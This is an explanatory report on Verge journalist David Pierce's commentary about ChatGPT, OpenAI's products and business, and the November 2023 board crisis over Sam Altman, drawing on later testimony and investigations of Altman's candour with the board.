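# David Pierce on OpenAI: ChatGPT, the company's products and the November 2023 leadership crisis

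## Who David Pierce is, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023

David Pierce is editor-at-large of The Verge, an American technology news site, and co-host of its podcast, The Vergecast. Much of his recent work is about AI products, including ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Three days later, while the outcome was still uncertain, Pierce and two colleagues recorded a 69-minute emergency episode about the firing. The next day, Altman reached a deal to return.

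### A reporter on consumer technology

Pierce was one of The Verge's first hires when the site launched in 2011, and was its deputy editor before leaving in 2015. He then covered personal technology at The Wall Street Journal and Wired, and later became editorial director of Protocol, a technology news site he helped launch. He returned to The Verge in April 2022 to write about "major tech companies and consumer technology" (Roush, 2022, *Protocol's Pierce hired by The Verge to co-host podcast*). He also writes Installer, a newsletter of recommendations. He has been reviewing products for more than a decade, according to *David Pierce*, a 2026 speaker biography from Cascade PBS. None of these jobs involved AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and he claims no expertise in it.

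Pierce usually tries things himself and tells readers how it went. In 2026 Google released an experimental app called Dreambeans, which turns the data the company holds about a person into short "stories". After using it for a couple of days, Pierce wrote in a note on his Verge author page, *David Pierce*, that it had given him useful information for a train trip, a lot of shopping recommendations, and AI-generated pictures of himself that he could not get used to. This approach makes him well placed to judge whether ChatGPT is a good product, but gives him no particular advantage in working out what happened inside OpenAI's boardroom.

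The Vergecast is The Verge's talk show about technology news and is slightly older than the site. In April 2024 The Verge listed two weekly editions: a Friday discussion of the news with Pierce, editor-in-chief Nilay Patel and Alex Cranz, and a Tuesday show in which Pierce and other staff talked about gadgets and software. By July 2026 The Verge had made it a daily podcast, which Pierce led from Monday to Thursday.

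Patel also hosts Decoder, a business podcast that often discusses company structure. The third speaker in the emergency episode was Alex Heath, a reporter who had joined The Verge in 2021 after working at The Information and Business Insider. Heath built his reputation on scoops, including on the OpenAI crisis, according to HumanX's *Alex Heath*, a conference biography. He has since left The Verge to start his own publication, Sources.

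Before the recording, Patel and Heath had spent the weekend on the phone with people close to the negotiations and had broken several stories. At the start of The Verge's *Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), the version of the episode released on Decoder, Patel said he was too deep in the details and asked Pierce to take listeners through the story. Pierce planned to cover the events in order, then the company's structure, then winners and losers. The show notes on the other feed, The Verge's *Emergency podcast* (2023), fairly describe Patel and Heath as joining Pierce after their weekend of reporting. The episode's factual claims about what Altman or the directors wanted usually rest on Patel's and Heath's unnamed sources. Pierce contributed the order of topics, many of the questions, and some of the interpretation.

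### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. To raise the money, they created a company that could accept investment but capped investors' returns. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced it in a post (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit.

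By November 2023 OpenAI's corporate structure had three levels. The charity, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top with its board of directors, followed by a holding company and then the commercial company. The commercial company sold ChatGPT and access to OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was its big outside investor.

The charity owned only part of the holding company, so the hosts of the emergency episode are simplifying when they describe it as the owner. Employees and investors also had stakes, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains. The holding company owned most of the commercial company, and Microsoft had a minority share. The charity's directors controlled every level through OpenAI GP LLC, a small management company that the charity wholly owned, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a legal analysis.

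So ownership was spread around while authority stayed in one place. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out directors who dismiss a chief executive they like. OpenAI's investors could not, and they had signed up on those terms: the commercial company's operating agreement advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". (OpenAI replaced this structure on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity is now the OpenAI Foundation and still controls the business, in which it holds 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%.)

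Six people sat on the nonprofit board in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a robotics engineer and entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University. Raconteur noted the even split and that the directors' duty was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". In 2019 there had been eight directors, five of them outsiders. Three of those five had since left and Toner had joined, so the outsiders now needed an insider's vote to form a majority.

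In its statement on Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that none of the independent directors held equity. OpenAI's founders had wanted roughly this arrangement, so that directors who might have to choose the mission over money would not lose money by doing so. The 2019 rules did not strictly require every outside director to hold no equity, but they allowed only a minority of the board to have a financial stake at any one time, which meant at most two directors on a board of six. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

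### From the firing to the return

The day before he was fired, Altman represented OpenAI at a summit of chief executives in San Francisco. Ten days before the summit, he had presented new products at DevDay, the company's developer conference.

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving. The company said the board had concluded after a review that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that it no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he quit within hours. Several other senior people also resigned.

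The effort to reverse the decision was public by Saturday 18 November. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision came from a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board, not "malfeasance". Khosla Ventures, an early investor, said it wanted Altman back and would support whatever he did next. The Verge then published *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023), which cited several unnamed people who knew of the talks. Kaur (2023) relayed the story for Reuters the same day under the same title, citing only The Verge.

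The Verge then reported that the directors had agreed "in principle" to resign and restore Altman, but had "waffled" and missed a 5 p.m. deadline meant to prevent a mass resignation. Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, compiled these reports for Fortune as they came in and could not tell whether anyone had resigned over the missed deadline. The claim of an agreement in principle should be treated with some caution because it comes from The Verge's anonymous sources and the directors were saying nothing in public. There is much stronger evidence that serious talks took place. The Information obtained a memo in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees on Saturday night that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back.

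On Sunday 19 November the two men went to OpenAI's headquarters to meet its executives. Murati, whom the board had picked two days earlier, was among those pressing for Altman's reinstatement. The sticking point was that she and other executives wanted the directors to resign as part of the deal. Bloomberg reported that Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, was in line for a place on a new board, along with someone from Microsoft. Microsoft had by then put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no board seat.

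The talks failed, and the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of Twitch, a video-streaming site. Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) dates the appointment to 19 November, while RTÉ's *Timeline*, which relies on Reuters, gives 20 November. The difference is probably due to time zones, since the decision came late on Sunday in California and Shear confirmed it early on Monday. Shear wrote that the board had handled Altman's removal "very badly", and he promised an inquiry.

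Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would be joining the company to lead a new AI research team. He added that he looked forward to getting to know Shear.

On Monday 20 November nearly all of OpenAI's employees, about 800 people, signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return, and threatening to follow him to Microsoft if the board refused. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had taken part in the firing and now said publicly that he deeply regretted it. That left three outside directors opposed by almost the entire staff. According to Reuters' sources, the board had meanwhile approached the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger and about becoming OpenAI's chief executive, and some investors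 were looking into legal action against the directors.

Pierce, Patel and Heath recorded their episode that Monday. They knew about the letter and Sutskever's change of mind, but not whether the board would give in. Pierce warned listeners at the start that more news might break before they finished.

On Tuesday night, 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new initial board, while the two sides were still settling the details, as 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* reported. Taylor would chair the board, joined by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director who remained from the old board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and the new directors agreed to an investigation of the affair.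 For those reasons, CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) judged that Altman's return was "not an all-out victory", though it also concluded that the people in favour of faster AI research had won.

Altman's return became official on Wednesday 29 November, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023). In their messages to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor said that Murati would return to her old post and that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers. Taylor promised an independent committee to oversee a review of what had happened. On 8 December, he reported that the committee, made up of himself and Summers, had chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale to conduct the review.

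### Which words are Pierce's

Pierce's fullest comments on OpenAI from that month are in the emergency episode and in an essay he published on 30 November 2023 for ChatGPT's first anniversary. The essay carries his name, but the episode is harder to use because the available transcript is machine-made, has no speaker labels and gets names wrong. Nilay Patel's name appears as "Eli Patel" when he introduces himself, and Mira Murati's appears as "Miriam Arati".

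Context identifies the speaker in some passages. Patel asks "David" for help, so the three-part plan that follows is Pierce's. Pierce almost certainly also leads the closing round, in which one speaker calls out names and the other two declare them winners or losers, because it was the last item on his plan. A speaker who says that "Alex and I" broke a story must be Patel. But long stretches of the conversation have no such clue, including much of the argument over whether a charity can govern a fast-growing business. This report credits Pierce by name only where the context or the audio identifies him, and attributes everything else to "the hosts".

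## How Pierce explains ChatGPT's success and judges OpenAI's products

Pierce explains ChatGPT's success as something nobody saw coming, including OpenAI. He first made the case in *ChatGPT started a new kind of AI race* (2023), published in March, well before the November crisis, and he has kept to it since. OpenAI had released the chatbot four months earlier as a "research preview", with a blog post that called it a sibling of an older model and asked users for feedback. Pierce called the post "a hilarious case study in underselling".

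People inside the company were surprised too. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted a report that some OpenAI employees had run a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president said it reached a million within five days.

Pierce also claims that the launch started a race. He repeats this in *The AI Race Accelerated by ChatGPT's Launch and Industry Competition* and adds that most of the best technology had until then stayed inside research labs. Google's reaction fits this. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) recalls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT. But OpenAI was already worried about competitors. It released ChatGPT mainly so that nobody else would upstage it, according to reporting summarised in Willison's *How ChatGPT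 Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. The AI companies knew they were competing, but they had not predicted how much the public would want the product.

### Why a text box worked

In the March article, which BusinessGhana republished in full, Pierce saw generative AI going in two directions. One was as a feature of products people already used, such as email and spreadsheets, which Google and others had been doing for years. The other was as a consumer product that people talk to directly, and he admitted that he would not have bet on it.

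Pierce starts with the history of interfaces. Early computer users typed commands and had to know exactly which ones. Icons and menus replaced the command line because they let people see what a computer could do. Chat brings typing back, but almost everyone already knows how to send a message. Chat can also grow, and Pierce's example was WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that became a platform for nearly everything.

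Pierce was just as clear about the drawbacks of chat, which is good for a quick question but poor for browsing a catalogue or buying a plane ticket. A blank box also doesn't show users what the system can do, so in early 2023 people were already selling prompts to each other and companies were hiring "prompt engineers" to write them. Pierce compared this to the days when only a few specialists could operate a computer.

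All of this explains why ChatGPT was easy to try, but it explains less well why ChatGPT succeeded when the chatbots of 2016, which Pierce also mentions, did not. Those chatbots had the same text box, but ChatGPT also had a model that could give a passable answer to almost anything. Pierce writes much less about the model than about the text box.

### How fast it grew, and how it made money

In the anniversary essay, whose text circulates as AIPressRoom's *ChatGPT turns one*, Pierce gave three figures for ChatGPT's growth that are not equally reliable: a million users in five days, 100 million after two months, and 100 million weekly users by November 2023.

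The first is the company's own count. The second is an estimate by the bank UBS, based on data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, as Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. It refers to people who used ChatGPT at least once in January 2023. Willison distrusted it because Similarweb infers traffic partly from browser extensions. He preferred a figure of just over 30 million users, which two people with knowledge of the numbers had given to reporters. Pierce printed the UBS figure without calling it an estimate. In March he had written that ChatGPT was "by some measures" the fastest-growing consumer app in history, but by November he had dropped the qualification.

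OpenAI announced the third figure at DevDay, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Holds First Developer Conference* (2023). Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use, so this figure is the best evidence of the three that ChatGPT had become a habit. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by December 2025. Pierce's argument holds even if the lower estimate for January 2023 is right, since 30 million is still 300 times the top guess in the office pool.

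He also thought OpenAI had managed something "almost impossible" as a business. It sold ChatGPT to individuals for $20 a month and sold other companies access to its models to build their own products on. A company that used OpenAI's models to compete with ChatGPT would still be paying OpenAI. This describes the revenue well but leaves out the cost of running the models. Two and a half years later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was still losing money on its data centres.

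### "Still not very good"

Pierce called ChatGPT the biggest winner of its own revolution, but added that "most of this technology is still not very good". He said language models made things up all the time, AI emails sounded like a machine, and anyone who looked at an AI image for more than a couple of seconds could tell what it was. He compared AI to self-driving cars, which became fairly good sooner than people expected but then needed an enormous amount of work to become good enough to use everywhere. He saw "absolutely no reason, right now" to expect AGI soon, "if ever".

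Much of that verdict is now out of date. By late 2026 the best models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. Signs of this were clear by February, when Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) quoted OpenAI describing GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". In programming, at least, the last stretch of progress was short, rather than long and slow as the self-driving comparison implied.

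The AGI claim had a weakness that was visible at the time. Pierce based it on a list of AI's faults in November 2023, which revealed very little about how quickly the technology was improving. In the next paragraph he conceded that AI was "already better than most people expected". He also expected the following year to move faster than the last one, and doubted that chatbots would fade as NFTs, the digital collectibles of 2021, had done. Those cautious forecasts have held up much better than the confident one about AGI.

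### DevDay and the GPT Store

At DevDay, on 6 November 2023, OpenAI tried to turn a hit app into a platform. For developers, OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) introduced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable model that could take in more text at once, and a toolkit for building AI assistants into their own software. For everyone else, OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people could customise with their own instructions and data without writing code. Axios' *OpenAI creates a market for sharing custom versions of ChatGPT* (2023) likened them to smartphone apps. In *Introducing GPTs*, OpenAI promised a store later that month and said that builders would eventually earn money based on how many people used their GPTs.

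Two weeks later, in the emergency episode, the hosts of The Verge criticized the plan, partly because they suspected it had helped cause Altman's firing. They questioned whether OpenAI would want to share revenue with someone whose GPT sends people marketing spam. GPTs could also use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, so a seller might offer an app for making deepfakes, realistic fake pictures of real people. The hosts doubted that OpenAI could stop this once millions of people were trying to sell things. They had heard at DevDay that it would use GPT to moderate GPT, and they thought the idea was ridiculous. One host had also left a question session with Altman believing that OpenAI had not worked out how much money to share or what the store would reward.

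The complaint about money was fair. Axios also found it unclear that day how the store would operate. The complaint about moderation is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can review millions of chatbots by hand and some automatic screening was inevitable. The hosts had no figures on how often that screening would fail, which was what mattered.

The GPT Store opened two months after DevDay, later than promised, and at first only to paying customers. By then users had made more than three million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, but that figure doesn't measure how much people used them. In December 2025 Pierce named custom GPTs among the additions to ChatGPT that had not worked. He follows the product closely, but he gave no usage numbers, so this is a reviewer's judgement. The hosts had worried that the store would be too busy to police, but if Pierce is right, it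 ended up not mattering very much.

The most pessimistic forecast in the emergency episode was wrong. In the closing round, one host said that ChatGPT was "probably over" because there might soon be nobody left at OpenAI to run it. ChatGPT was still running ten days later, when Pierce celebrated its first birthday.

### The code red

In early December 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a code red of his own. The company would focus on ChatGPT and delay other work, including advertising, shopping features and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Pierce and Patel discussed the memo in The Vergecast's *It's code red for ChatGPT* (2025). The transcript again lacks speaker labels, but the two men take different sides and refer back to each other's examples, so it is easy to tell who is making most of the arguments.

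Pierce gave two reasons for the memo. Many people now thought Google's Gemini was the better product, and OpenAI had recently made ChatGPT more cautious and less inclined to flatter its users, who responded by using it less. He called this the technology industry's "engagement trap", in which the more responsible version of a product may also be less popular.

Patel thought language models could not do what Altman had promised investors. When he asked ChatGPT what a transmission service for his car would cost, it offered to find a cheaper garage nearby, then gave him prices from Canada. He thought the model could select words without understanding what they meant, and that no product manager could fix this.

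Pierce drew the opposite lesson from the same story. He said existing technology could already find a cheaper garage, but nobody had built the product because everybody was waiting for a bigger model to solve the problem. He thought ChatGPT had plenty of room to improve even if the models never did, and that web search was the only meaningful thing OpenAI had added since the launch. If he were in charge of AI, he said, "everybody is going to shut up about AGI for two years" and make things that people would pay $10 a month for. In his written introduction, *It's code red for ChatGPT*, he also asks what would be left to build if the technology never got any better.

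This is the clearest statement of what Pierce wants from OpenAI, and it follows from his 2023 articles. He was still complaining, as he had then, that a blank text box left people guessing. In 2023 invented answers were first on his list of faults, but by 2025 he thought most users hardly cared about them.

Pierce saw a problem with his own advice. OpenAI had raised so much money that a fairly good, fairly successful product would count as a failure. It needed ChatGPT to be "unprecedentedly" successful to pay for everything else. Patel said the target was to replace both Google search and the iPhone. A useful tool for calling garages would not achieve that, and announcing one might even frighten investors who had paid for AGI.

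The hosts probably made the position sound more desperate than it was. Fortune judged that OpenAI was not in a life-threatening crisis, since ChatGPT had been the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that year and Disney had just agreed to invest $1 billion. The pause on advertising was also short. By 18 January 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) had run the headline "OpenAI finally does ads".

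### Google's lead

Pierce had been impressed by Google's position for some time. In January 2025 he wrote *Google's Gemini is already winning the next-gen assistant wars*, and a year later he widened the claim in The Verge's *Gemini is winning*. The second article argues that a winner in AI needs four things at once: a top model, a lot of computing power, products people already use, and access to their personal data. Google had all four. Pierce did not expect its lead in models to last, since a new best model was appearing "every six weeks".

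The occasion was a deal with Apple for Gemini to power a new version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. Fortune (2026) wrote that the iPhone had about 1.5 billion users and that access to them might be worth more to Google than the roughly $1 billion a year Apple was reportedly paying. The deal helps with only some of Pierce's four requirements, though. Evans noted that the models would run on Apple's devices and computers Apple controls, and that Google would not see individual users' data.

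ChatGPT still had a big lead in users in December 2025, but Google was stronger financially, as Patel had stressed in the code red episode. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that Google's quarterly advertising revenue had risen 16% to $77 billion, with AI helping to sell the advertisements. Google can pay for its AI out of profits, while OpenAI has to keep persuading investors. That supports Pierce's view that Google was in the best position to win, though it does not show that people had stopped choosing ChatGPT.

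### Coding, and the app for everything

By April 2026 Pierce had turned his attention to a different rival. In *The AI code wars are heating up*, published in The Verge's newsletter The Stepback, he described programming as perhaps "the first truly mainstream AI use case" and the first potentially great AI business. Code suits language models because it is structured and well documented, there is a huge amount of it to train on, and anyone can check it by running it. Microsoft and OpenAI released a coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, in 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT.

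For years AI coding tools needed constant supervision. In late 2025, Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model. Developers tried it over the holidays in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and found that a few sentences of instruction could produce a working prototype. Pierce summed up their reaction as "it works". OpenAI's Codex was a strong competitor, but a senior OpenAI executive told her team to drop its "side quests" and concentrate on catching Anthropic.

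This counts against both sides of the December argument. Patel had said that agents did not work because language models were not good enough, but within weeks programmers were relying on one. Pierce had said that the industry needed better products more than better models, but by his own account Claude Code, on sale since early 2025, took off because of a better model. Neither man can claim that coding settles the garage question, because a wrong price from Canada does not cause a crash the way faulty code does.

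Pierce still doubted that most people were ready for these tools, which required them to read code and answer technical questions, but he urged readers to try them anyway. He suggested letting Claude Cowork, a simpler version, tidy a downloads folder. He warned that the cheap plans would buy less over time. OpenAI had just added a $100-a-month tier for heavy users of Codex, five times the price of the subscription he had written about in 2023.

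According to the same article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all "trying to build AI super apps", single apps in which people would do most of their computing, and all three seemed to regard coding as a core part of them. For OpenAI, this was another attempt at what it had tried with the GPT Store, this time with more capable software. Pierce had given ChatGPT "as good a shot" as anyone at becoming the place where people use AI, because of its size and name. A super app would still have to overcome his oldest objection, that people facing an empty box do not know what to ask for.

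Pierce and Patel discussed OpenAI again in The Vergecast's *Fear and loathing at OpenAI* (10 April 2026), this time talking about a New Yorker article on whether Altman could be trusted. On 8 May, the podcast discussed OpenAI's plans for a phone. Pierce had written in the anniversary essay that companies would try to use chatbots to move people beyond the smartphone, and that he "wouldn't bet against screens anytime soon".

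## How the Vergecast hosts explained the firing, and what later evidence showed

When Pierce, Patel and Heath recorded the emergency episode on 20 November 2023, OpenAI's directors had given only one public reason for firing Altman, which was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The hosts spent much of the recording looking for a bigger reason. Evidence that has come out since, much of it given under oath, mostly supports the board's reason.

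### What the hosts thought had happened

Pierce recalled that the first theory to spread on Friday night was that OpenAI had split between people who saw it as a research project meant to make AI good for the world and people who saw it as a gigantic business. He said the theory began as an educated guess and that some reporting then supported it. The hosts had decent grounds for believing this. In The Verge's recording, they pointed out that earlier versions of the same quarrel had led to the founding of Anthropic. They also cited a report in The Atlantic that Sutskever had burned a wooden effigy representing AGI that does not do what people want at a leadership retreat. The board's choice of Shear as chief executive also seemed to fit, because he had publicly called for AI development to slow down.

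One host, whom OpenAI had briefed before DevDay, focused instead on the timing. He expected the affair to turn out to be "a classic business dispute", with safety playing some part. He said OpenAI had rushed out a major expansion, which had probably pushed somebody on the board too far. He inferred from the absence of leaks that something had gone wrong very recently, because details of a months-long quarrel would have reached reporters.

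This inference was sensible but wrong. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". The people involved had kept quiet. Sutskever was terrified of what would happen if Altman learned they were talking to the board, according to a biography of Altman covered in Transformer's *Book Review*.

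Patel put more weight on people's beliefs about AI. He had told Heath that The Verge should one day run the headline "the rich people are crazy", because both those who wanted to speed AI up and those who wanted to slow it down talked about it with religious fervour. He thought that people who believed they were building something that could destroy the world would not act like ordinary executives and would kill the company for their principles.

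The best evidence for this is that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger, which Sutskever confirmed in court. But the directors gave in the day after the recording, and Sutskever said he had changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, made the opposite criticism. In an April 2026 interview with Patel, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he said that many people who had raised urgent concerns "just folded like napkins" when they saw which way things were going.

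The hosts also blamed the board, which one of them called too small and too inexperienced. Its job was to tell Altman he had gone too far and threaten to fire him. Instead it just fired him, and gave Microsoft a minute's notice.

This criticism has held up best. According to OpenAI's summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review, the old directors acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Farrow quoted a former director who called the board "very JV" (junior varsity, a school's second team). Altman was partly responsible for the board's small size. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* points out that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. One was LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, whose departure in March 2023 tilted the board away from business interests, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment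 problem*. All of this helps explain why the firing failed, but not why the directors wanted Altman gone.

### Shear's postscript

The hosts had a useful clue in Shear's post announcing his appointment. He wrote at the end that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. He said the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have accepted the job without its support for selling OpenAI's models.

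The speaker who raised this, probably Pierce, found it frustrating. He had been ready to accept that OpenAI wanted to become a research organisation again, since that was "at least a decision". If Shear was right, he asked, "what fight are we having here?" He said somebody must know the answer, but no satisfying one had come out.

Shear's denial that the firing was about safety turned out to be roughly right. There was reason to distrust him, since the board had just hired him and could fire him, and the hosts had already laughed at his promise of an independent review for that reason. But he was known for wanting to slow AI down, so he had little to gain by denying that safety was the cause. The conversation moved on to DevDay almost at once. The hosts' discussion of the words "consistently candid" was mostly about how brutal they were.

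Pierce had not settled on an explanation ten days later, after Altman's return. In the anniversary essay, which AIPressRoom reposted, he wrote that nobody outside knew exactly why the board had acted. He suggested a power play between directors and executives, a disagreement over safety, "or something else entirely". He was right to be cautious, but in the sentence before, he still told it as a story about speed, writing that the company had been "ripped in two" by how fast ChatGPT had grown and how fast OpenAI had tried to make money from it.

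### What the directors held against Altman

WilmerHale finished its review in March 2024, after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board's public statement had been accurate and that the board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", OODAloop (2024) reported. The review also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

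OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Farrow reported that WilmerHale gave its findings orally and wrote no report, whereas its investigations of Enron and WorldCom had run to hundreds of published pages. The two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board with Altman's help. These are good reasons to doubt the summary's conclusion about whether Altman deserved to lose his job. Its account of the former directors' thinking is more believable, because they have described it in much the same way and had no reason to help OpenAI.

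Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She gave a fuller account in video testimony for Musk v. Altman, the 2026 trial in which Elon Musk accused his fellow OpenAI co-founders Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission. She said the firing had no single cause and attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

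*The Optimist*, a 2025 biography by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives the most detailed account. It reports that Murati and Sutskever, two of Altman's own executives, set the firing in motion, not the outside directors, as was commonly assumed. Murati later testified that her main worry was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In a 52-page document for the board, Sutskever alleged a "consistent pattern of lying" and supported many of his examples with screenshots from Murati.

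Several of the complaints had nothing to do with how safe OpenAI's products were. Mowshowitz lists them from Hagey's reporting:

- Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund, and had not told the board.
- He promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research, which cost it months of work.
- He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written. McCauley had said no such thing.

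Mowshowitz thinks the last of these was enough to justify firing him. The argument is strong if the account is true, since directors cannot supervise a chief executive who lies to them about one another to get rid of one of them. The account also means that Pierce's "power play" explanation was partly right. In *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai read Hagey's account largely as one of power struggles. Altman was trying to push out a director, and during the dispute over who ran research, Sutskever had begun looking for a way to replace him.

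### Where candour and safety overlap

Other complaints concerned Altman's statements about safety checks. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Mowshowitz, summarizing Hagey, describes the same kind of incident, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and adds that OpenAI's head lawyer denied having said it did not need the board's review.

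GPT-4 Turbo was one of the main announcements at DevDay, so the host who blamed DevDay was closer to right than the WilmerHale summary suggests. Murati's complaint, though, was about whether Altman had told her the truth. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI risk, thought skipping the review for GPT-4 Turbo was "not crazy".

Hagey reported two similar cases. Altman said that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without that board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

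The directors worried that they could not rely on Altman to tell them whether the checks had happened. In none of these accounts do they try to stop a product that he insists on releasing. But for a charity set up to make AGI safe, being unable to rely on its chief executive for this information is a safety problem even if every product is harmless. Sutskever himself connected Altman's conduct to safety when he testified that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

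Mowshowitz argues that the story of a revolt by "the safety people" was false and that Altman's allies spread it. He is right that there was no such revolt, but safety may still have played a part in the firing, because his own list of Altman's offences includes three failures involving safety reviews.

The hosts' sources probably led them to emphasize the wrong things. Patel told Farrow that somebody had called him that Friday evening to say there would be an attempt to get Altman back. The directors would not talk. Patel said he eventually warned sources, "This will go away if you don't start explaining yourself." Mowshowitz thinks the directors stayed quiet largely to protect Murati, yet they did not tell even her why they had fired Altman, and she soon joined the campaign to reinstate him.

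In Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, Casey Newton wondered whether it would have mattered if the board had published its complaints on the first day. It might have, since some investors who fought for Altman's return told Farrow they would have been more worried had they known the details.

### How Altman and OpenAI have replied

Altman denies the main charge. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings", said he did not know about some of the accusations, and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". He has said that he held the Startup Fund in his own name temporarily, for tax reasons. The arrangement lasted two years, according to the passage from Newton in asator's *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?* He conceded more to Farrow, saying that he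 tended to please people and avoid conflict, that this had caused problems earlier in his career, and that he was moving past it. OpenAI's board has backed him since the review, when it "unanimously concluded" that he and Brockman were the right leaders.

Wanting to please people could well lead someone to promise two researchers the same job, but it is a weaker explanation for falsely telling a colleague that the lawyers had approved something.

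His accusers have interests too. Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies, and both signed the letter demanding his return. But Sutskever said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a lot by damaging the company. The books and the New Yorker investigation share many sources, so they should not count as separate confirmations of each incident. But the investigation did reach beyond the 2023 dispute. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people and drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic.

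The trial did not settle who was telling the truth. On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk's lead lawyer responded with one word, "Appeal", according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

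### How the forecasts turned out

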